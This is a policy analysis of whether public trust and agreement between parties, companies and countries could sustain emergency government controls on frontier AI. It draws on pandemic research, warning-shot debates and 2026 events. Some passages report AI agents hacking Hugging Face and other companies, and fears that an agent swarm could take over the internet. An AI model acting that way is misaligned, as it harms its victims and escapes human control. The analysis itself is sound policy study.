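The most ambitious study of trust in the pandemic, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022), estimated infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted them for things governments can't readily change, such as altitude and the seasons, and then tested 28 possible explanations for the remaining differences between countries, one at a time.

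Countries with more trust had fewer infections. In the model, infections worldwide would be 12.9 per cent lower if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3 per cent lower if every country had at least as much trust in other people as Denmark. Infection rates had no meaningful relationship with trust in science or with official scores for pandemic preparedness and health-care capacity.

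The 40 per cent figure holds only if trust itself caused the lower infection rates, and Bollyky and colleagues state that their study could not show this. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and inequality, either of which might have increased infections independently of trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, which links higher social trust to fewer deaths, has the same problem.

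The proposed mechanism has gaps as well. Trust was related to higher vaccination rates in richer countries. But the study's closest measure to obeying a shutdown was how much people reduced their movements, and the researchers reported a clear link between that and lower corruption only. Trust was associated with fewer infections even before vaccines arrived, so it may have worked through something the researchers did not measure, such as mask-wearing or honest answers to contact tracers.

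### From millions of people to a few companies

Pandemic rules worked only if millions of people changed their behaviour every day. At first, an AI shutdown order needs compliance from one developer, or perhaps a dozen companies if the government wants to halt frontier training nationwide. Anthropic's customers could not keep using Fable 5 after the company turned it off. We can therefore learn very little from the numbers on distancing and infection about whether a first order would work.

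The pandemic evidence becomes more relevant if a dangerous model is open-weight. Once people have copies on their own machines, a government has to persuade or force many of them to delete the model or stop using it, and some will refuse. Partisan gaps as large as those Allcott and colleagues measured would then matter. Cooperation from most people can shrink an epidemic, but it might not prevent a disaster if even one copy of the model remains.

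With a closed model, the public's role comes mainly later, when people have to live with the effects of the controls. The opponents of a halt to training would mostly be developers, their investors and customers waiting for the next model. This group is small but can afford good lawyers. Withdrawing a popular model would affect far more people, including voters who had never thought about AI policy before losing a tool they use at work.

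Financial loss may not decide which side those voters take. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a survey of 6,383 American adults in which party affiliation predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. In 2026, Ramsay and Gallagher found that opposition to the Iran war went well beyond anger at petrol prices. If an AI order became a partisan cause, compensating businesses that lost a service would help them but might not win over the order's critics.

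Engineers differ from voters and shopkeepers because there are few of them, they can often judge the technical evidence themselves, and officials need their help to find every copy of a model and every computing job that uses it. A government could manage without majority support for some time, but it would struggle without the few hundred people who understand the system, so it has good reason to show them the evidence even when it must stay secret from everyone else.

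### Could an unpopular order last?

The June order is the best argument that emergency controls need little public trust or political agreement. President Trump's approval rating was about 39 per cent, and security experts quickly organised against the decision. Anthropic still obeyed within hours, and no court, legislature or public protest got the models switched back on.

The law also gives the government an early advantage, since an order can stay in force while judges consider it. If officials act through a confidential "is informed" letter and the company keeps quiet, the public may not know there are controls to oppose.

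Others reply that a contested order will not last, because opponents will sue, evade it or get it reversed. One of Anthropic's customers did sue in June. Political agreement helps a government in court. Congress backed Roosevelt's bank closure within days, but it never backed Harry Truman's steel seizure, which the Supreme Court struck down.

Customers and developers can evade emergency controls legally. Customers who lose access to an American model can switch to a Chinese open-weight one. Businesses that believed the danger was real might avoid a similar model, but those that thought the order was political would switch, and the government would have disrupted its own industry without removing the capability. Developers could also shift work to data centres abroad, though a large training run is hard to move quickly.

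The government withdrew the June controls after 18 days, but nobody has shown that criticism from Congress and security experts changed officials' minds. The episode therefore supports the claim that a government can start a shutdown without much agreement, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the government could have kept one going for six months. It also involved a single developer that chose to cooperate. A rival with more money, more political allies or less to lose might have refused.

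How much trust and agreement a government needs depends mostly on how long the controls last and how many companies they cover. To suspend one company's model for a few days, it needs a valid statute, a cooperative company and a handful of officials who agree on what happened, but not a rally in public support. To stop several companies for months, it would need opposition leaders who were at least willing to stay quiet, and probably a vote in Congress. After the first few weeks, it would also need to give the public reason to believe the danger remained, which gets harder the better the halt works.

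Governments can arrange some of that agreement before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments define in advance the conditions that would trigger crisis powers, subject to democratic accountability. Legislators may find it easier to agree on a trigger while nobody knows which party will be in office or which company's model will set it off. Outsiders would still need to be able to check whether the trigger had been met. If the only proof were a classified test, the public would have to take the government's word for it, and the controls would again depend on the trust that the trigger was supposed to replace.

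## Would an AI crisis unite or divide parties, states and companies?

People who fear advanced AI have argued for years about whether a "warning shot" would produce the political agreement that lasting controls need. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to convince doubters but mild enough to survive. Until recently, both sides had to draw on examples from other fields, such as pandemics. The second half of 2026 offers a first, limited test in AI, because the year's incidents were alarming but none caused mass casualties.

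### The warning-shot debate

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is cautiously hopeful about the effects of a crisis. It argues that governments rarely regulate a danger that exists only in forecasts, but that they might discuss pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight after a visible failure, because campaigners could then point to something that had already happened. The post does not assume that the response would be good, and suggests deciding on it in advance, before panic and self-interest set in. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

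Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the opposite view in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had told colleagues that improving governments' handling of biological risks would be a practice run for AI. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this should be far easier than restricting AI, because the research depends on public money and a handful of scientists, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. Yet he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions.

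Several replies objected that COVID-19 was only one case. One commenter pointed to the strong responses to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug, and to the tracking of dangerous asteroids, which began without a disaster. The commenter thought governments act when harm is sudden, when it might affect decision-makers personally and when options are already available. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have.

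Soares's argument is complicated by an earlier case. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research after laboratory accidents that killed nobody, yet the COVID-19 pandemic had led to no comparable pause by the time he wrote. The most likely reason is that nobody disputed what had gone wrong in the laboratories, while people disagreed bitterly about the origin of COVID-19.

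Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, also expects disputes of this kind. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients through the machines it controls. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. She argues that an incident works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. A reply to Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

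If the hopeful side is right, an incident should win new support from both parties, let governments consider proposals that were previously impossible, and change the minds of some influential people. The sceptics expect people to argue over what happened and what it meant, then lose interest, with governments changing little of what they do.

### Public opinion before and after July

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65 per cent answered "too little", and in June and July 68 per cent did, a difference well within the margin of error. The second survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility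 for the break-in.

The intrusion does not seem to have changed many minds about the pace of development either. In February, 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, an AP-NORC poll put the share at 64 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The comparison is rough because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, an answer very few people gave in the later poll.

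People did come to care more about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. Support for more regulation rose much less over the whole period, from 60 to 66 per cent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) uses a stricter measure, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

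Most of the rise in concern came after August, so the July intrusion cannot fully explain it. By September the heads of the leading companies were publicly warning about AI and an election campaign was under way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that experts' warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. The warnings of September 2026 may have worked better because they referred to a real event.

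But Americans were also turning against the industry for other reasons. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Before-and-after polls cannot separate these causes. An experiment that described an AI disaster to a randomly chosen half of its respondents could, but it would measure their reaction to a few paragraphs, without weeks of politicians arguing over whom to blame.

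Democratic and Republican voters mostly agree on regulating AI, though Democrats are more supportive. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), large majorities of both said that AI rules should put the public interest ahead of innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. According to Common Dreams, a September poll by Data for Progress found that most Republicans supported even the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

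The parties' voters differ more over how fast AI is moving and how much harm it could do. An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers. Far fewer respondents saw a high risk of human extinction, and Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to do so.

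| Question | When and whom | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–March, 1,330 adults | 65% | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The same | June–July, 1,320 adults | 68% | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Rules should put the public interest before innovation | May, 1,002 registered voters | 80% | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
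| Support a temporary pause and a superintelligence ban | September, over 1,300 likely voters | 68% | 72% | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Want more regulation of AI | Early October | 66% | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too fast | Published in October, adults | 64% | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| High risk of human extinction | October, adults | 33% | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

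CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. An emergency halt described as temporary would therefore start with more public support than one with no end date.

Voters' attitudes can also follow the party in power. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, confidence had fallen to 44 per cent among Democrats and risen to 56 per cent among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely moved. Two surveys cannot prove that the change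 of president caused this shift, but attitudes could reverse again under another president.

### Congress, the president and the election

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) appeared in *Fortune* the day after OpenAI's admission. Some of what followed in Congress fits the hopeful prediction that a crisis would unite the parties. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a second bipartisan bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, that would require developers to publish the case for their models' safety, report critical incidents and submit to audits.

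Both partnerships began before the July intrusion was disclosed. The kill-switch bill was already written, and Obernolte and Trahan had been revising their proposal for some time. The incident brought both bills publicity and gave their sponsors a reason to hurry. In August, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quoted him arguing that Congress should pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies. Four months later, Congress had passed neither bill.

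President Donald Trump rejected new AI guardrails on 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance was suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them", which felt to him like a Trojan horse. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, had accused Trump of nodding off at the wheel.

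Support for controls on AI is not confined to one party. In the same statements, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He has never objected to restricting a model when he chooses to, only to laws that would apply regardless of his choice. A crisis could therefore produce a drastic federal order very quickly and still leave the parties as far apart as before on legislation.

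Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign the one-page accord on self-policing, which he called "morally binding". The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it and told reporters it was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both men could support the accord because it did not settle whether legislation should follow.

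The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and some of their members are already preparing to use their majorities to address AI. Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December. He is set to chair the committee on health, education and labour, where he could hold hearings. Gioino also reports that Jim Himes, who is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, objected when Republicans left his Democratic colleagues out of private interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

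AI probably did not decide the election. In October, three times as many people named the cost of living as a top issue as named AI, according to Navigator Research. The Democrats had not won the public's confidence on AI either. The AP-NORC poll found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party with it.

After January, Democrats will decide which bills get a vote, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A law on AI emergencies will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes. Hearings need neither, so a divided government's first visible response to a crisis is likely to be an argument over who failed to prevent it.

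### Companies after the incidents

One reply to Soares suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down together even if it failed to move governments. But another commenter cited a prediction market that gave only a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. He had previously said what kind of evidence would change his position, and he changed it when that evidence appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify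 recklessness". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping humans in control of AI. This episode is the best evidence that a crisis could unite AI companies.

The companies changed their behaviour less than their language. OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other more independent products at the end of September, on the same day as the White House accord. That day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the models in the July attack had such capabilities.

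A company that slows down alone may achieve little. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one developer would slow the field by less than 10 per cent, because the developer's researchers would move to rivals and its cloud providers would find other customers. The company would also lose its influence over policy, and its collapse would discourage others from copying it. The estimate is a guess, but companies do have an incentive not to slow down alone, which explains why the executives asked for a coordinated slowdown instead of announcing their own.

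Some parts of the industry drew different lessons. Soon after the incident, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) emphasised that commercial models' safety guardrails had blocked its investigators, while no usage policy bound the attacker. Both those who wanted tighter controls on powerful models and those who wanted defenders to have unrestricted ones could cite the July attack.

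Companies had already taken opposite sides in elections. Backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

### The slowdown lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying customers nationwide. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the case relies mainly on the executives' public statements of 12 September.

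In a longer version of the report, Huamani (2026) adds that the complaint cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, who described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide by itself to slow down, but they object to companies agreeing to do so, which they call a "shortcut".

This looks like weak evidence of a conspiracy. American antitrust law requires an agreement, and it isn't obvious that executives made one by publicly welcoming a rival's essay. Their companies also kept releasing products. But even if the suit fails, it may lead companies' lawyers to tell engineers not to discuss a pause with competitors, and those engineers may be the people who most need to talk in the first hours of a crisis.

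Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Both could be right about different conversations, because sharing details of an attack in progress carries little antitrust risk, while agreeing to postpone new models carries much more. A government order to every developer would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement. Vance, who is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, overlooks this reason for asking. Companies may want protection from competitors, but they may also want to do something together that they cannot lawfully arrange among themselves.

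### When one company is to blame

Suppose one developer's model causes a disaster. Its rivals can argue that the technology is dangerous and everyone needs stricter rules, which would cost them money, or they can blame that developer's carelessness. If officials accept the second explanation and restrict only that developer, its customers and staff will look elsewhere, and its rivals will gain from the crisis.

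Rivals of the company responsible for the crisis can try to restrict it without naming it. They can recommend a rule based on a feature that company has and they lack, such as a certain size, a certain kind of internal testing or weights that anyone can download. The AI Kill Switch Act shows how much such details matter. Lieu has said that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. That is a sensible technical reason, but the bill would burden closed developers and exempt some of their competitors.

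The June order against Anthropic gave rivals this kind of opening because it restricted only one company. There is no public evidence that a competitor asked for the order. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown.

Blaming a company for an accident is risky for a rival that may have the next one. Within weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked other companies during tests. Neither company could then easily present the problem as OpenAI's alone, and two months later both signed the same accord as OpenAI. Companies are more likely to accept common rules when each expects to have an accident.

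### States and Washington

California and New York passed frontier safety laws with reporting rules in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Republicans in Congress had already tried to stop states from making such rules. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in mid-2025, and a Republican congressman proposed a temporary one that September. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

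The Obernolte–Trahan bill would take away some of the states' power over AI through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In exchange, developers would accept federal audits and incident reports. Earlier attempts at preemption offered the states little in return. A crisis makes this trade more attractive to people who want safety rules quickly, since one federal law would cover every developer. It also makes the trade riskier, because Congress could replace state rules that work with federal duties that an unwilling administration does not enforce.

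In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI and 15 per cent preferred the states. Democrats and Republicans both leaned towards Washington, though a third of respondents were unsure. But in a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a group that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, 56 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to block it. These results are compatible, because people can want Washington to take charge and still object to it forbidding states to act when it has done nothing itself.

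In an emergency, a governor of California could respond to an attack by ordering a San Francisco developer to shut down a model that federal agencies were using to defend against it. The company would have to answer to both governments, and a court might need days to decide which one prevailed. Disagreement is more likely when the governor and the president belong to different parties, since each can win support from their own voters by accusing the other of recklessness or panic.

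### What would favour agreement?

| Condition | Agreement is more likely if | Division is more likely if | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Investigators identify the system quickly and show their evidence | Rival explanations circulate for weeks | OpenAI admitted responsibility after twelve days |
| Victims | Many people can see who was hurt | Only specialists understand the harm | AI models broke into several companies, with no reported deaths |
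| Blame | People blame a foreign attacker, or every company fears being next | People blame one company or the president's own policy | Blame spread from OpenAI to other companies and to Trump |
| Office | The president supports the controls and the opposition has a say in them | One party can gain by blaming the other | Republicans held the White House and Congress |
| Remedy | A limited proposal with sponsors in both parties is ready | The choice is a sweeping ban or nothing | Two bipartisan bills were available, and neither passed |

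Agreement requires knowing the cause of a crisis, but knowing it was not enough in this case. In Elmore's imagined scenario, hospitals don't work out in time what killed their patients, whereas OpenAI identified its own models as responsible for the attack within two weeks. It later let three outside researchers study the attack for six days, and their 91-page report revived public interest weeks after the event, according to Platformer. By then few people disputed what the models had done, but people disagreed about what it meant, as Gwern had expected. More evidence about the attack could not settle whether Congress or the president should control the response.

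Visible deaths would put far more pressure on politicians than a break-in at a technology company, so the sceptics' prediction that governments would do little has held only in a mild case. But deaths would not guarantee unity. Americans united after the September 11 attacks, which were sudden and had a foreign culprit, but in 2020 they divided by party within days of the first pandemic restrictions.

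The president's attitude may matter more than any of this. If Trump asked for a shutdown law after a deadly incident, many Democrats would have reason to vote for it, because 80 per cent of their voters already thought the government had done too little. But the law would give new powers to a president whose handling of AI most Americans disapprove of, so Democrats would probably want court review and an expiry date in return. If Trump opposed such a law, Democrats could not pass it unless dozens of Republicans defied him.

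## Would an AI crisis unite or divide countries?

Unlike a president and a Congress that disagree about AI, the United States and China do not answer to the same courts and voters, so nobody could make either government join the other in halting frontier development after a disaster. Diplomats have failed to agree on binding AI rules in ordinary times, and some researchers think only a crisis could change that.

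### The argument that a crisis would help

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in March 2026, describe a deadlock over international AI rules. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to sign a treaty that binds them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology and are reluctant to support strict rules. A severe crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse for these countries than cooperation.

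They do not think this would happen automatically. From past crises, they identify four factors that decide whether lasting rules follow. Framing determines whether governments see an incident as one company's failure or as a threat to everyone. Somebody needs legitimate authority to act quickly. Governments need existing channels, such as forums, treaties and emergency procedures, because a crisis usually speeds up the channels already in place and rarely creates new ones. Finally, incentives have to stay aligned long enough for the new rules to survive after attention moves on.

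The WannaCry attack of May 2017 illustrates the importance of existing channels. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but very little changed internationally, because no international body had the jurisdiction or procedures to respond.

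The four factors are plausible, but a handful of cases cannot show which matters most, and the researchers drew the factors partly from the crises they use them to explain. The factors also give little reason for optimism that an AI crisis would unite countries. No international body has authority over frontier developers, and most national AI safety institutes can only test and advise. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally and occurs in a field, such as banking, where governments already trust the experts, but an accident at one American laboratory would meet neither condition.

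### Treaties drafted in advance

Their main proposal is to write the agreements before the crisis. Governments would settle the core of a treaty in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to check compliance. The rest would come in modules, so negotiators could choose the parts that fit the emergency. Existing institutions would enforce the treaty where possible. A government could agree to the text without bringing it into force, so it could support preparation without yet giving anything up.

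A draft agreement to pause AI development, for example, could define what counts as a large training run, list the data centres covered, name the inspectors and set an expiry date. After an incident, leaders would only have to decide whether to start the pause.

The model for drafting an agreement before a crisis is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. American officials had led the drafting of a text years earlier, and it was ready when political support arrived, which is good evidence that a draft saves time once countries agree. But no sudden disaster produced that support, so the amendment is poor evidence that a crisis makes countries agree.

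The proposal would also let governments put off the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until the treaty comes into force. That is sensible for many treaties, but China's main objection on AI is to verification, so a draft that left verification for later would not break the deadlock. Some preparation needs no treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI.

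### Chernobyl, the banking crisis and COVID-19

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

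Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this partly to the agency, which gave Cold War rivals a place to negotiate, and partly to a threat to life that nobody could ignore. Negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. This is a better example of drafting in advance than Kigali, because here a disaster led countries to turn existing text into binding law.

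But the conventions required little, and no country had to close a reactor or change how it ran one. Governments decided those questions for themselves. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, while France kept building reactors. A similar agreement on AI would require a government to report an escaped model but leave it free to keep training new ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider the 2008 financial crisis the most successful case. All the major economies were in trouble at once, officials understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks already had the tools and contacts. The Group of Twenty (G20) became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

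Countries cooperated less in the weeks before the G20 leaders first met, in November 2008. On 30 September Ireland guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of its main banks. This gave savers in other countries a reason to move their money to Ireland, which put pressure on those countries' governments to offer guarantees too. On 8 October Britain froze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank, because it feared that Iceland would not repay British savers. It used an anti-terrorism law that also allowed it to freeze assets in response to threats to the British economy. Yet on the same day, the Bank of England and five other central banks cut interest rates together.

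Britain therefore cooperated with other countries and acted against Iceland within hours. The rate cut helped every country that took part, but repaying British savers would have cost Iceland money. An AI crisis would involve both kinds of problem. Governments would probably share technical details of an attack, since doing so would improve everyone's defences. They would find it harder to agree on whose companies had to stop.

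In early March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through Italy, Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment and France requisitioned masks. Both measures applied to other members of the European Union, including Italy, which had asked its partners for help. Later that month, the EU put controls on exports to the rest of the world, and Germany lifted its national ban. The EU could repair the damage fairly quickly because its members had already accepted common trade rules and a body to enforce them. The World Health Organization had no comparable power. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the global response as a failure, which they blame on weak institutions, disputes about where the virus came from and governments that put their own supplies first.

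| Crisis | Where governments worked together | Where they acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on warning and assistance | Decisions about their own reactors |
| Banking crisis, 2008 | Interest rates, then the G20 and new bank rules | Ireland's guarantee, Britain's freeze of Icelandic assets |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Removing trade barriers within the EU | Bans on exporting medical supplies |

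In an AI emergency, the scarce resource might be a model that finds and repairs software flaws. Each government would want its own hospitals and banks to have it first.

### How allies reacted to the June order

The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a small example of this. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, the other members of the Group of Seven (G7). G7 leaders met in France the following week.

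European politicians mostly responded by calling for European models. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian report, collects several reactions. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation which depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, used the American safety measure to argue against safety rules in Britain, complaining that his country had emphasised safety over opportunity and built "the brake".

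The European Commission's response was milder. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also called the order another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The term "digital sovereignty" covers several aims. Thorsten Holz, a German computer scientist, defines it as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require a country to make everything itself.

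Researchers disagreed about how Europe should get access to capable models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Röttger is probably right about the next few years, because the leading French developer, Mistral, has fallen far behind and Europe lacks large data centres. But a contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not have honoured it without breaking American law. Europe would have had to rely mainly on the trade threats.

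It is hard to tell how much the order changed beyond what politicians said. 24 часа's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by *Politico*, says the Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty a week earlier. The News International says French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. Kelly cites a survey in which 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services, but the survey came from Proton, which sells alternatives to American services.

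It is also unclear whether foreign customers moved to Chinese models because of the order. They had good reason to consider switching, since Washington cannot withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that a company has already downloaded. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on open-weight models for long, because commercial developers may stop releasing their weights.

If Europe succeeds in building its own frontier models, a worldwide halt would be harder to agree in a later crisis. Such a halt depends mainly on the United States and China today. Each country that builds its own model because it no longer trusts the United States to provide access adds another government that has to agree. Britain decided to build its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with it in 1946, and the number of nuclear powers grew.

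### National controls in a shared crisis

The British government rejected a kill switch partly because blocking models at home would not stop their development elsewhere. That is a strong argument against a halt in Britain alone, but a much weaker one in the United States, where the frontier models come from. If every government accepted it, none would be the first to halt development.

Britain is also less able to judge the danger than it once was. LBC cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British government's testing institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. If the United States asked Britain to join a halt because of something that model had done, British officials would have to rely on American evidence.

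Both leading AI powers are giving themselves more ways to cut off foreigners' access to their AI. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app, which the American order in June restricted. Chinese officials could use the rules to stop a company from installing a closed model abroad, but not to control open weights that had already spread, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

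American controls focus on chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes new restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent advanced processors in overseas data centres. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and they have ordered few. These rules slow Chinese developers, which would give the United States more time during a halt of its own, but they make it harder to persuade China that an American proposal for a joint pause is about safety.

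### US–China talks in 2026

America and China have nevertheless agreed to talk. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. Less than two weeks later, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

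China and the US held this first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This used a channel that already works, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI.

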